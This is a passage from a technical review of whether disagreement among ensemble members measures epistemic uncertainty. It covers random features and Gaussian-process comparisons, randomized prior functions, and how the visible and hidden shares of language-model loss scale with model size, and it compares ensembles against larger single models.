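The data, the kernel and the posterior variance are the same in every row. Going from 111 to 1,101 features makes the ensemble variance a hundred times smaller, although no more is known about the function being learned. The labels also distort the scale of the ensemble variance. Expressing house prices in cents instead of dollars multiplies it by 10,000, but with a fixed kernel the posterior variance doesn't change. The scale matters to a user who sets a fixed threshold for trusting a prediction, but not to one who only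 wants to know which input to label next.

Even the ranking can fail with more realistic features. A ReLU feature of a one-dimensional input x has the form max(0, ax + b), with a and b random. If the feature is positive on two training inputs, its values there determine a and b, and therefore its value on every other input. The remainder at a new input then depends on the feature's training values, but the formula requires the two to be independent, so the factor that multiplies the posterior variance can change from one input to the next.

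Dern and colleagues illustrate this with one training example, one feature and two new inputs that have the same posterior variance. The factor is 12.5/9, or about 1.39, for the first input and 12.5/16, or about 0.78, for the second. Adding features does not make the factors equal. For very wide learners in the same setup, they are proportional to 0.72 and 1.28, so the learners now disagree more about the second input.

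Dern and colleagues ran a simulation with six training points on a line and 200 ReLU features. They estimated the ensemble variance from 20,000 learners and plotted it next to the posterior variance. Both were essentially zero at the training points, which every learner fits, but they differed substantially between and beyond those points. They also differed with another activation function and with two-dimensional inputs. The paper compares the two measures visually and does not count how often they rank a pair of inputs differently, so it is hard to say how badly the mismatch would affect a user who relies only on the ranking.

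### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot reduce

The Gaussian-process comparison assumes that posterior variance is the right target. In the preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) questions the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove.

In Young's example, inputs come from two regions. A single hidden flip of a fair coin determines the label of every input in region 1. Each label in region 0 is a separate, independent coin flip. All the training examples come from region 0.

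Anyone predicting a label in region 1 faces one bit of uncertainty. It is epistemic, since someone who knew the hidden result would have no doubt. A single label from region 1 would remove it, but a million more examples from region 0 would not reduce it. Young therefore separates epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data can remove from epistemic uncertainty that only a different source of data can remove.

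In a noisier version, labels in region 1 match the hidden result only 90% of the time. Someone who knew the result would still have 0.469 bits of aleatoric uncertainty, so the epistemic part is 0.531 bits, or 0.368 nats (using natural logarithms). Examples from region 0 never reduce the epistemic part, but ten labels from region 1 reduce it to about 0.006 nats or less.

Real training data may contain a few examples from the neglected region. The uncertainty then vanishes eventually, but this can take many examples. Young derives a bound which implies that if one training example in 10,000 comes from region 1, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 7,800 examples.

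### Members that all learn the same doubt

A well-trained ensemble can agree completely about region 1. Young considers networks that train on many small problems, each with its own hidden coin flip. A network receives the region 0 labels of one problem as input and learns to predict a label in region 1. The region 0 labels give no information about the flip, which is equally often 0 and 1, so the best prediction is always 50%, and networks that learn it will agree.

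Young proves that disagreement between such networks goes to zero under three main assumptions:

- The networks can represent the best prediction.
- No other prediction has an equally low expected loss.
- With enough training, every seed leads to that prediction.

The epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368 nats throughout. The ensemble's mutual information would equal this only if half of its members predicted 10% and the other half 90%. The training loss penalises such members, because each would be confidently wrong on many of the problems.

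In the experiment, Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the noisy version and repeated this ten times. After 10 training steps, the mutual information averaged 0.231 nats, which came from the random initial weights. After 30,000 steps, it had fallen to 0.00035 nats. Both values were too low, so the further training increased the error.

The second assumption is the most restrictive. An ordinary image classifier trains on one dataset, and if that dataset contains nothing from region 1, many different predictions for region 1 fit the data equally well. The theorem therefore applies to systems that learn to make predictions from example sets across many tasks, and we can infer little from it about a typical deep ensemble.

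The collapse also leaves the total uncertainty intact. Each member predicts 50%, so the averaged prediction correctly has an entropy of one bit, but the standard decomposition wrongly counts all of it as aleatoric. This doesn't affect a user who defers to a human whenever the averaged prediction is uncertain. But a user who collects labels where the mutual information is highest would skip region 1, even though one label there is more useful than any number from region 0.

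### Starting weights that training never changes

Young analyses models trained on a single dataset, using a linear model with noise-free labels and more weights than examples. Training starts from random weights with variance α² and reduces the squared error in small steps until the model fits every example.

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for the input (x₁, x₂), and its only training example is the input (1, 0) with label 3. Training moves w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ has no effect on the prediction for this example. For the input (0, 1), each model in the ensemble therefore predicts its initial value of w₂. If the initial values of w₂ have standard deviation α, the ensemble variance at this input is α², which is 0.01 for α = 0.1 and 100 for α = 10.

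In general, split a new input into a part that is a combination of the training inputs and a part perpendicular to all of them, and call the second part u. Young shows that

ensemble variance = α² · ‖u‖²

Suppose the true weights are random with variance τ². The correct posterior variance is then τ²·‖u‖², so the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct value. Nothing in ordinary training makes α equal to τ, since practitioners choose the starting weights to make training work well. In an experiment with 60 weights, 20 examples and ensembles of 256 learners, Young varied α from about 0.03 to 10. The measured variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, and it equalled the posterior variance only where α equalled τ.

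Young's conclusion that epistemic uncertainty does not appear in the formula for disagreement is too strong. The factor ‖u‖², which measures how much of an input lies in directions that the training data never covered, is the same in the ensemble variance and the posterior variance. As in the Gaussian-feature formula of Dern and colleagues, disagreement ranks the inputs correctly but has the wrong scale. A few held-out labels would be enough to correct the scale, because a single number, (τ/α)², converts the ensemble variance into the posterior variance at every input. Dividing the squared error of the averaged prediction by the ensemble variance gives an estimate of that number.

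This correction depends on the linear model. The features of a deep network change during training, and its starting weights affect both how well it trains and what it predicts far from the data, so the right correction may differ from input to input, as it does with ReLU random features.

### Choosing the starting noise deliberately

If disagreement reflects noise from initialisation, one can choose that noise to represent one's beliefs before seeing data. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) give each ensemble member a second network, the *prior function*, whose random weights never change. The member's prediction is the sum of the prior function and a trainable network, which is adjusted until the sum fits the data. Each member also trains on its own noisy version of the data. Far from the data, the members keep disagreeing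 because their prior functions differ.

Osband and colleagues prove that for linear models with Gaussian noise, this method produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. The simplest case has one unknown weight w with a prior variance of 1, and one observation y of that weight with a noise variance of 1. Bayes' rule gives a posterior mean of y/2 and a variance of 1/2. A member of the ensemble draws a prior value a with variance 1 and a noisy label b with mean y and variance 1. It then picks the correction c that minimises

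(b − a − c)² + c²

The solution is c = (b − a)/2, so the member's final weight is a + c = (a + b)/2. Its mean is y/2 and its variance is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2, as required. Without the prior value, the member's weight would be b/2 and its variance only 1/4, so noisy labels alone account for half of the uncertainty in this case.

The method addresses Young's linear argument because the ensemble variance equals the posterior variance at every input if the random starting function is drawn with the same variance τ² as the true weights. It also removes the dependence on width in the Gaussian case. Infinitely wide learners without prior functions would all agree when trained on noise-free labels. If each learner instead has a prior function drawn from the Gaussian process with the learner's own kernel, the variance between them is exactly the posterior variance, with no division by p − n − 1.

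The user still has to choose a scale for the prior functions. Doubling every prior function quadruples the variance where there are no data, and Osband and colleagues treat the scale as a setting to tune. But the scale is now an explicit assumption about how much the unknown function may vary, and the user can defend or revise it without also changing how the trainable network starts.

The evidence from deep networks comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. Osband and colleagues used a grid where each correct step carries a small penalty and only an unbroken series of correct steps earns a reward. A program that explores at random needs twice as many attempts for each extra row. If an ensemble has never seen a reward, its members may all learn to predict zero everywhere, which leaves the program no reason to explore. With prior functions,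 some member usually predicts a reward in an unvisited state, and the program explores by following one randomly chosen member for a whole attempt.

Of three 20-member ensembles, one had no prior, one had a penalty that pulled the weights towards their random starting values, and one had prior functions. Only the ensemble with prior functions coped with large grids, in tests of up to 60 rows, and its learning time grew roughly with the cube of the number of rows. The penalty hardly helped, perhaps because a network has so many weights that keeping them near their starting values does little to control its output. In a second task, swinging up and balancing a pole, only the ensemble with prior functions ever earned a positive reward.

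These results show that deliberate disagreement can be useful for exploration, but not that its size is right, since a program can explore well with a variance several times too large. Osband and colleagues call their linear results "sanity checks" and claim no guarantee for deep networks. Prior functions also would not prevent the collapse in Young's two-region experiment. Training sets a target for the predictions in region 1, so a trainable network with enough capacity would learn to cancel its prior function and output 50% like all the others.

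## The view that disagreement shows part of the uncertainty, and more of it in larger language models

The first two views compare disagreement with either the error rate or the posterior variance, and the two match only under special conditions. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues instead ask how much of a language model's avoidable error shows up as disagreement. They find that disagreement shrinks as language models grow, but the errors the models share shrink faster. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the avoidable error, though still only about a tenth in most of the models they tested.

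### Splitting the avoidable loss

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Even a perfect model has some loss, because no model can predict text with certainty. Its average loss is the *noise floor*, E, and any average loss above E is avoidable.

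Let L̄ be the average loss of an ensemble's members and L(pool) the loss of their pooled prediction. Subtracting L(pool) and adding it back gives

L̄ − E = [L̄ − L(pool)] + [L(pool) − E]

The left side is the avoidable loss of an average member. The first bracket is the spread, which is the visible part because pooling the members reveals it. The second bracket is the hidden part, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call invisible. It is the error that all the members share, including any caused by the limits of their architecture. The split has the same form as the Krogh–Vedelsby identity, with the noise floor added.

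### Why the choice of pooling matters

Arithmetic pooling averages the members' probabilities. Geometric pooling averages the logarithms of the probabilities, then divides by a constant Z so that the results add up to 1. For any token y,

log pool(y) = average of log q(y) over the members − log Z

The pool's loss is therefore lower than the members' average loss by exactly −log Z, whichever token comes next. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer geometric pooling because this lets them calculate the spread on a given context from the predictions alone.

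Suppose only two tokens, A and B, can follow a context, and two models give A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Then Z = √(0.8 × 0.5) + √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.949, and the spread is 0.053 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The table compares two possible truths.

| | A follows in 50% of cases | A follows in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of the members | 0.805 | 0.527 |
| Noise floor | 0.693 | 0.325 |
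| Spread with geometric pooling | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Hidden part with geometric pooling | 0.059 | 0.150 |
| Spread with arithmetic pooling | 0.064 | 0.035 |

The geometric spread is the same in both columns, while the arithmetic spread depends on the truth. The hidden part differs by a factor of 2.5, and the two models' outputs don't show which value is correct.

### The role of calibration

The split holds for any models, calibrated or not, but calibration matters for whether the avoidable loss can be called epistemic uncertainty. A language model is fully calibrated if, whenever it outputs a particular set of probabilities, the next tokens follow those probabilities. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that the avoidable loss of such a model equals the information about the next token that is in the context but missing from the prediction. If a model is poorly calibrated, part of its avoidable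 loss is over- or underconfidence, which rescaling its probabilities could remove without the model learning anything more about language.

To test this assumption, they fitted corrections that take only a model's probabilities as input and applied them to new passages. The corrections lowered the loss of 45 public models by less than 0.34%. For their own small models, the corrections removed less than 1% of the estimated avoidable loss. This test can miss miscalibration that the chosen corrections cannot fix, so it only shows that the calibration error is at least this large. The assumption still looks reasonable for models that have only been pretrained, the kind they studied.

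### How the two parts change with size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mostly measured models that others had trained and released:

- Pythia, with six to ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 405 million parameters
- DataDecide, with three seeds per size from 7 million to 1.28 billion parameters, trained on one of two text collections, C4 or Dolma
- Delphi, with three seeds at each of 11 sizes from 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters
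- Qwen, with pairs that match a Qwen2.5 model to a Qwen3 model of similar size

Including reruns and variants of these and other models, there were 72 comparisons. The largest paired DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-V3.1, which have 671 billion parameters each. The researchers also trained their own character-level models, which predict one byte at a time and have 0.9 to 170 million parameters. They scored the models on 96 passages of web text collected in August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Losses are per byte because models divide text into tokens differently.

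In every family, the spread fell roughly as a power law, N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters and γ ranged from about 0.08 to 0.20. Within a family, each tenfold increase in size therefore multiplied the spread by roughly the same factor. The table shows the exponents from the fits that treat the visible and hidden parts as separate power laws, and its last two columns are calculated from those exponents.

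| Family | Parameters | Spread exponent | Hidden-loss exponent | Spread kept at ten times the size | Hidden loss kept at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70M–405M | 0.200 | 0.285 | 63% | 52% |
| DataDecide C4 | 76M–1.28B | 0.162 | 0.240 | 69% | 58% |
| DataDecide Dolma | 191M–1.28B | 0.152 | 0.256 | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen pairs | 0.5B–15B | 0.118 | 0.276 | 76% | 53% |
| Delphi | 447M–9.7B | 0.200 | 0.326 | 63% | 47% |
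| Character-level | 0.9M–170M | 0.082 | 0.170 | 83% | 68% |

In the DataDecide C4 models, disagreement shrinks as the models get larger, but the visible share of avoidable loss grows. At 76 million parameters, about 9 of every 100 units of avoidable loss are visible as disagreement, and the other 91 are hidden. In a model ten times as large, the visible units fall to 6.2 and the hidden units to 52.4, so 10.6% of the remaining loss is visible.

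The visible share grows slowly with model size. Extrapolating the fitted laws to a trillion parameters gives a share of 17% for this family and between 13% and 33% for the six families. Even if these extrapolations hold, most of the avoidable loss would still not show up as disagreement in ensembles of very large models.

### Comparison with the random features theory

In random features models past the interpolation threshold, the private part of the error vanishes as the models grow, while the shared part stays constant. The private share therefore falls with size, whereas in the language models it rises, but the language models are also in a different regime. Members of the Pythia seed ensembles have at most 405 million parameters and were trained on 300 billion tokens, so they are presumably far too small to fit all their training data. In the random features theory, the private share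 also rises with size below the threshold, from 82% at half a feature per training example to 98% at 0.9 in the earlier noise-free example. The match is only partial, because the private part itself grows there, whereas the spread of the language models falls.

The growing share also seems to require that data increase along with model size. A common formula for a language model's loss has one avoidable term that falls with parameters and another that falls with training data:

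loss = E + a·N^−α + b·D^−β

Here D is the number of training tokens. If N grows while D stays fixed, the second term, b·D^−β, stays constant. Members trained on the same text share much of the error caused by the limits of that text, so the hidden part would eventually level off while the spread continued to shrink. The visible share would then fall, as it does in wide random features models. The fits for Pythia cannot rule this out, because all Pythia sizes were trained on the same amount of data, and a constant data term looks the same as a higher noise floor.

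### What else affects the spread

The spread falls more slowly on hard tokens. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues sorted tokens by how uncertain a separate model, OLMo-7B, was about them, then compared the same tokens across Pythia model sizes. The larger Pythia models agreed much more closely on easy tokens, but disagreement on hard tokens persisted, so hard tokens accounted for a growing share of the spread. This may explain why the overall exponent is so small, although nobody has derived the power law from it.

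More context made little difference to the spread beyond a short initial stretch. The spread was larger on specialised text, such as chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and formal proofs, than on web text, but it still fell roughly as a power law with model size.

In the character-level models, the spread also changed little as training data increased beyond 25 bytes of text per parameter. More data would be expected to reduce epistemic uncertainty, so this result fits poorly with the claim that the spread measures part of it. The result is easier to explain if disagreement depends largely on the model and how it is trained.

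Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found a stronger effect of data in image classifiers. They measured epistemic uncertainty as mutual information, using ensembles of five or ten networks and several methods that need less computation. The uncertainty usually fell as a power of the number of training images, but in one set of networks, an optimiser that favours flat minima made it rise with more data. When they fine-tuned the language model Phi-2 on different amounts of data, the uncertainty stayed flat, probably because the fine-tuning data were tiny compared with the data the model had already been trained on.

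Rosso and colleagues found mixed results for model size. Uncertainty fell slowly in vision transformers, with power-law exponents below 0.2. In ResNets it was flat with one method and rose with another. In these experiments they produced the varying predictions from a single training run, for instance by randomly switching off parts of the network, so the results are little evidence of how often independent runs disagree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that such power laws describe only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty.

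### An unknown noise floor

Calculating the hidden part requires the noise floor, which nobody knows for real text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it by fitting power laws to 28 of the public ensembles. The best fit was 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. They set the upper limit at the lowest loss any model achieved on the passages, since no model's average loss can be below the noise floor.

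The estimate of the floor does not change the spread, but it greatly changes the visible share. The shares below are calculated from the measured losses and spreads of the DataDecide C4 models. A floor of zero is unrealistic but shows the direction of the effect.

| Parameters | Average loss | Spread | Visible share if floor is 0.334 | Visible share if floor is 0.260 | Visible share if floor is 0 |
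|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76M | 0.688 | 0.0336 | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| 191M | 0.617 | 0.0273 | 9.7% | 7.7% | 4.4% |
| 371M | 0.573 | 0.0247 | 10.4% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| 598M | 0.547 | 0.0243 | 11.4% | 8.5% | 4.4% |
| 1,280M | 0.510 | 0.0208 | 11.8% | 8.3% | 4.1% |

With the highest floor, the share rises at every step. With the lowest plausible floor it barely changes, and with a floor of zero it falls. For the public families, the trend reverses at floors between 0.14 and 0.20. These values lie outside the plausible range, but that range depends on the assumption that both parts of the loss follow power laws, so it is not independent evidence for the power laws.

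A second estimate avoids the noise floor. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues treated a stronger model's predictions as the truth and measured how far the smaller models were from them on each context. For the Qwen pairs, the stronger model had 72 billion parameters. The visible share again rose overall with size in all five families, and in the larger public models, spread predicted this distance better than a single model's entropy did. This supports the view, but if the stronger model makes the same mistakes as the smaller ones, the estimate of avoidable loss omits those mistakes and the visible share looks too large.

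### Two fits that the data cannot separate

The exponents in the table depend on the assumption that the visible and hidden parts each follow a power law. The usual assumption in work on language model scaling is instead that the total avoidable loss follows one. If the total and the visible part both followed power laws and the total fell faster, the visible part would eventually exceed the total. That is impossible, so at least one of the laws would have to break down at some size. With separate laws for the two parts, the visible share approaches 100% but never exceeds it.

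Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the two descriptions by leaving out one model size at a time and predicting its loss from the others. For Pythia, the typical error was 0.0075 nats per byte with a single law for the total and 0.0085 with separate laws. For the Qwen pairs on recent text, it was 0.0032 with either. The two descriptions diverge only for models larger than those available, so the present data cannot show how the visible share behaves at very large sizes.

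The exponents also depend on which models are included in the fit. The spread exponent for Pythia is 0.138 across all five sizes but 0.200 without the two smallest, which the fits for the separate parts exclude. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also drop Pythia runs with unusually high loss, and keeping them gives an exponent of 0.169 across all five sizes. For DataDecide C4, including the two smallest sizes lowers the exponent from 0.162 to 0.128. All these values describe a slow decline, but the differences matter when extrapolating to models a thousand times larger.

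### Members that are not independent

Only 28 of the 72 public comparisons come from the group of models that differ by seed. The others also involve changes in training data, training procedure or architecture, and some members share part of their training, which reduces their spread. The usual correction for small ensembles assumes that the members are independent draws from the same distribution, so it is only a rough rescaling for a pair of models from two Qwen generations.

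Another problem is that pooling a good model with a poor one can produce a large spread and still do worse than the good model alone. The Qwen exponents are therefore weaker evidence about seeds than those for Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi. Delphi's larger models also trained on more data, so its exponents mix the effects of size and data.

The trend appears in several model families trained by different groups, so one training recipe is unlikely to explain it. But all the measurements come from one recent preprint that other researchers have not yet replicated, and the largest models in its seed ensembles have 9.7 billion parameters each.

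### Several models or one larger model

If the spread falls more slowly than the avoidable loss, ensembles should eventually become the better use of a fixed budget. Compare S models of N parameters each with one model of S × N parameters, trained on the same data. Both options have the same number of parameters and need about the same computation. The ensemble has the lower loss if pooling its members helps more than enlarging one of them:

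(1 − 1/S)·c·N^−γ > a·(1 − S^−α)·N^−α

The left side is the spread of S members, with c setting its scale. The right side is the improvement from the larger model. If α is larger than γ, the right side falls faster, and the two sides are equal at

N = [a·(1 − S^−α) / (c·(1 − 1/S))]^(1/(α − γ))

Above this size, the ensemble performs better. The two exponents are so close that the crossover is very hard to locate. For Pythia, they are about 0.191 and 0.138, so the bracket is raised to a power of about 19, and a 10% error in it changes the predicted size by a factor of six. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues calculate that, for plausible noise floors, two Pythia models would start to outperform one of twice the size somewhere between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per model.

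One can also spend the same computation on a single model that is only √S times as large but trains on √S times as much data. This single model performs better, so under the same laws the crossover occurs at a larger model size. For DataDecide C4, which has different exponents and its own data schedule, the predicted crossover at equal training computation is between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per model.

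Most of the ensembles tested on web text are below the crossover and have a higher loss than the larger model, but the gap generally narrows with size. An ensemble of three 6.5-million-parameter character-level models had a loss 0.058 nats per byte higher than a single 21-million-parameter model. The gap was 0.031 between an ensemble of three 51-million-parameter models and a single 170-million-parameter model. All the models trained on the same amount of data, and in both cases the single model had about a tenth more parameters than the ensemble had in total.

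In one DataDecide comparison, two models with 371 million parameters each had a lower pooled loss (0.5594) than a single model with 759 million parameters and the same data budget (0.5650). A model with 598 million parameters, trained on more data with nearly the same total training compute, matched the pair's loss. The models were at different stages of their learning-rate schedules, which may have put the larger ones at a disadvantage. On the specialised texts, where ensemble members disagree more, many ensembles beat single models of equal budget.

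These results are compatible with the experiments of Abe and colleagues, in which a wider image classifier matched an ensemble, because their networks may have been below the crossover.

### Ensembles when data are scarce

Ensembles help most clearly when models are trained on the same text many times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models on only 200 million tokens and asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computation. They first tuned a single model at each of four sizes. The best weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was up to 30 times the usual value. With this tuning, the loss fell steadily as model size increased, and a fitted curve predicted a loss of 3.43 nats per token for an infinitely large model.

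They then pooled separately trained models with 300 million parameters each. The fitted limit for infinitely many members was 3.34, and three members were enough to get below 3.43, the fitted limit for single models. The fitted curve for single models gives about 3.47 at 1.4 billion parameters, the largest size they trained. The limits are extrapolations, but repeating the single-model fit with three seeds moved its limit by at most 0.02, much less than the 0.09 gap between the two limits.

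Kim and colleagues average the models' outputs before these become probabilities, which is the same as geometric pooling, so the spread can be calculated from their losses. A single 300-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.57, and the spread of an infinite ensemble of such models is about 0.23 nats. Making the single model infinitely large would lower its loss by only 0.14 nats. Ensembles of smaller models did less well, and even infinitely many models with 150 million parameters would have a higher loss than a single infinitely large model.

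Training each member for longer with less weight decay lowered the ensemble's limit from 3.34 to 3.27, although these settings were worse for a single model. Sollich and Krogh had found the same advantage of over-fitted members in their linear case. Increasing both the number and the size of the members gave the lowest limit, 3.17.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with 100 million tokens. Its recipe lowered the loss by more than 0.15 nats compared with earlier recipes, and the loss kept falling with more computation spent on ensembling. Part of that gain comes from better training settings, so it does not measure the benefit of ensembling alone.

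Random features models cannot produce this kind of crossover. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves that, for a fixed total number of features, one large model always has the lowest expected error if its ridge penalty is set to the best value. Even an ensemble with unlimited features cannot beat the infinitely wide model. So in that theory, the spread never exceeds the gain from a larger model, however large the members are.

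Kim and colleagues also tuned the penalty for their single models, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain why their ensembles did better. They point to a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li in which a network tends to learn only one of several features that would each classify the data well, and separately trained networks learn different ones. Random features models don't include this mechanism because their features are not learned. If it operates in language models, two separately trained models can disagree because each has learned a useful feature that the other missed, and a larger single model may miss such features too.

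## Whether trained networks lose disagreement as they grow

The random features theory predicts that disagreement fades as learners grow, while part of the error remains. But the theory keeps each learner's first layer fixed, whereas all layers of a real network are trained. Experiments on image classifiers show much the same pattern, except that disagreement fades slowly and even the widest networks tested still disagree.

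### Seed variance in deep networks

In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) trained networks with five hidden layers to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They trained 20 networks of each size on 10,000 images, varying only the initial weights. Training stopped once every training image was on the correct side of the boundary by a fixed margin.

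The test error peaked at the interpolation threshold and then fell slowly as the networks grew. Averaging the outputs of the 20 networks made the error nearly constant beyond the threshold. Most of the benefit of a larger network therefore came from less disagreement between networks, as in the random features theory. The curve that Geiger and colleagues fitted to a single network's error levels off at 5.4%.

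They explain the rate of decline with the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. This kernel is a sum over many units, so its random fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√h, where h is the number of units per layer. The number of parameters N grows roughly as h², and the trained network inherits the fluctuations of its kernel. This gives

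typical deviation of one network from the average ∝ N^(−1/4)

ensemble variance ∝ N^(−1/2)

The variance falls as 1/h, where h is the width, which is the same rate as for very wide random features models. The decline looks slow when plotted against the number of parameters because doubling the width quadruples that number.

As in the random features theory, the disagreement rate is proportional to the typical deviation, so halving the rate takes 16 times as many parameters. The extra error from the seed again shrinks faster, in proportion to N^(−1/2). A small shift of the boundary corrects some predictions and spoils others. Because the shifts average to zero, these first-order effects cancel, leaving an extra error that depends on the square of the shift.

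Geiger and colleagues call this a scaling argument rather than a proof. When they fitted the exponent for the extra error to the data, they got −0.42 instead of −0.5. The spread of the language models in the previous section fell even more slowly, but those models were probably below the threshold.

Geiger and colleagues then trained a small network with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of channels per layer from 2 to 2,048. The threshold was just below 28 channels.

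| Channels per layer | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of 20 averaged networks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 64 | about 67–72% | about 80.5–80.7% |
| 1,280 | about 77.5% | at most 80.7% |

The last entry is an upper bound, based on the reported 80.7% accuracy of the best ensemble of any width. Averaging raised accuracy by at least 8 percentage points just past the threshold, but by at most 3.2 points at 1,280 channels. The part of the error specific to each network shrank a great deal, but about 19% of the images were still misclassified after averaging.

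The average of 20 networks slightly past the threshold was more accurate than the average of 20 much wider ones. This departs from the random features theory, in which the infinite ensemble makes the same predictions at every width past the threshold. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the kernel of a finite network changes during training, which means that the network learns features. This may also explain why the language model ensembles of Kim and colleagues beat the fitted limit for a single model.

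### Decision boundaries around the threshold

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues compared networks on blends of images rather than on the images themselves (*Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*). They took three CIFAR-10 training images and recorded the class each network predicted at 2,500 points on the plane through them in the space of all possible images. Their reproducibility score is the share of points where two networks predict the same class, averaged over 500 planes, so it equals 1 minus the disagreement rate on these blends.

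They varied the width of a ResNet-18 from 1 to 64 filters, the standard size, and trained each version for 4,000 passes through the data. They trained one set of networks on clean labels and another on labels with 20% random errors, which were the same in every run. For the networks trained on the incorrect labels, test error reached a local minimum at width 4, peaked at width 10 and then declined.

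At width 10, the decision regions of the networks trained on noisy labels broke into many small fragments that differed between runs. By width 20, the boundaries were much smoother. Very narrow and very wide networks both had reproducible boundaries. With clean labels, the boundaries changed little beyond width 4, so the instability depends heavily on label noise.

Reproducibility was also higher in wider versions of another architecture, the wide residual network. But it depends on the type of architecture as well as the width. When trained with ordinary gradient descent, an MLP-Mixer, another type of image network, had higher test accuracy than a vision transformer (82.0% compared with 75.5%) but lower reproducibility (66.5% compared with 75.1%).

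The optimiser also affects disagreement. Adding SAM, a method that favours flat minima, cut disagreement between ResNet-18s on the blends by about a fifth, from 16.3% to 12.8%, but cut their test error by less than a tenth, from 4.7% to 4.3%. A user who compared the two sets of networks by their disagreement would overestimate how much SAM had reduced test error.

### Averages that stop disagreeing

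Kirsch offers a simple reason why large networks might agree. If one groups the members of an ensemble into sub-ensembles and averages within each, the averages become more alike as the groups grow. The total mutual information splits into two parts:

disagreement among all members = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

As the groups get larger, their averages approach the same limit, so the first term on the right goes to zero. The members of each group remain as diverse as before, but comparing only the group averages shows no disagreement in the limit.

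Kirsch sorted 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 into progressively larger groups, from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information between them on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, concentrated on smaller values. Their ability to tell SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images also declined, but slowly.

Part of that decline comes from the design, because the number of groups fell as their size rose, and two groups give a poorer estimate of scatter than 24. If variance is the measure, going from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12 lowers its expected value 23-fold. Averaging accounts for a factor of 12, and having fewer groups accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9.

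Kirsch's smaller experiments avoid this problem by keeping the number of groups at ten. In one of them, small neural networks fitted four noisy points on a sine curve, with 1 to 64 networks in each group. The disagreement still shrank steadily as the groups grew. It also shrank with random forests, which are averages of many decision trees.

Kirsch proposes that a single wide network works like an average of models, because each unit in a wide layer adds up the outputs of many others, and calls this implicit ensembling. Dern and colleagues prove an exact version of the idea for random features models past the threshold. For trained networks, it remains a hypothesis. The results above don't establish it, but Kirsch supports it by recovering differing sub-models from one wide network.

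### A weaker signal that ranks inputs equally well

Kirsch also trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks on MNIST at several widths. The narrowest networks had 64 units in the first hidden layer and 32 in the second, and the widest had 128 times as many in each. The foreign inputs were photographs of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset. The last column gives the AUROC for mutual information, which is the probability that a random clothing photograph has higher mutual information than a random digit. The ratios are calculated from the two columns before them.

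| Width multiplier | Accuracy on digits | Mutual information on digits | Mutual information on clothing | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 5.7 | 0.824 |
| 4 | 98.6% | 0.0233 | 0.192 | 8.2 | 0.840 |
| 32 | 98.7% | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 10.0 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 98.5% | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 11.5 | 0.848 |

Disagreement on digits fell by 76% from the narrowest to the widest networks, while the error fell by only about a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%. Yet disagreement became slightly better at identifying the clothing.

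These results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score by four would leave it unchanged. Here the scores for digits fell about fourfold and those for clothing only about twofold, so the ratio between them doubled. Ranking inputs therefore works as well as before, but many of the clothing photographs that scored above a threshold set on narrow networks would now score below it.

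The ranking does not always hold. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, in a 2024 preprint, found the same slight improvement for networks trained on MNIST but a marked deterioration for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10. The score is also not specific to foreign inputs. On a set of deliberately ambiguous digits, the widest networks had a mutual information of 0.081, not far below the 0.110 for clothing.

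The table also shows that the decline stalls. Mutual information is roughly proportional to variance when the members differ little, so if variance were proportional to 1/width, mutual information would have fallen by about three quarters between the multipliers 32 and 128. It fell by only 13% on digits and did not fall at all on clothing.

According to Geiger and colleagues, infinitely wide networks with different initial weights do not quite converge to the same function, although Kirsch writes that they do. An untrained network already computes a random function whose variance does not shrink with width, and training suppresses this randomness mainly near the training examples. Some disagreement therefore remains elsewhere even at infinite width, as in Young's linear models. In random features models trained to the smallest possible weights, this remaining disagreement disappears.

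Images of clothing are unlike any digit, so differences left over from the networks' starting functions could explain why disagreement on those images stopped falling. But the networks were also trained on the data in different orders and with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and Kirsch did not separate these sources of disagreement.

### Agreement caused by architecture

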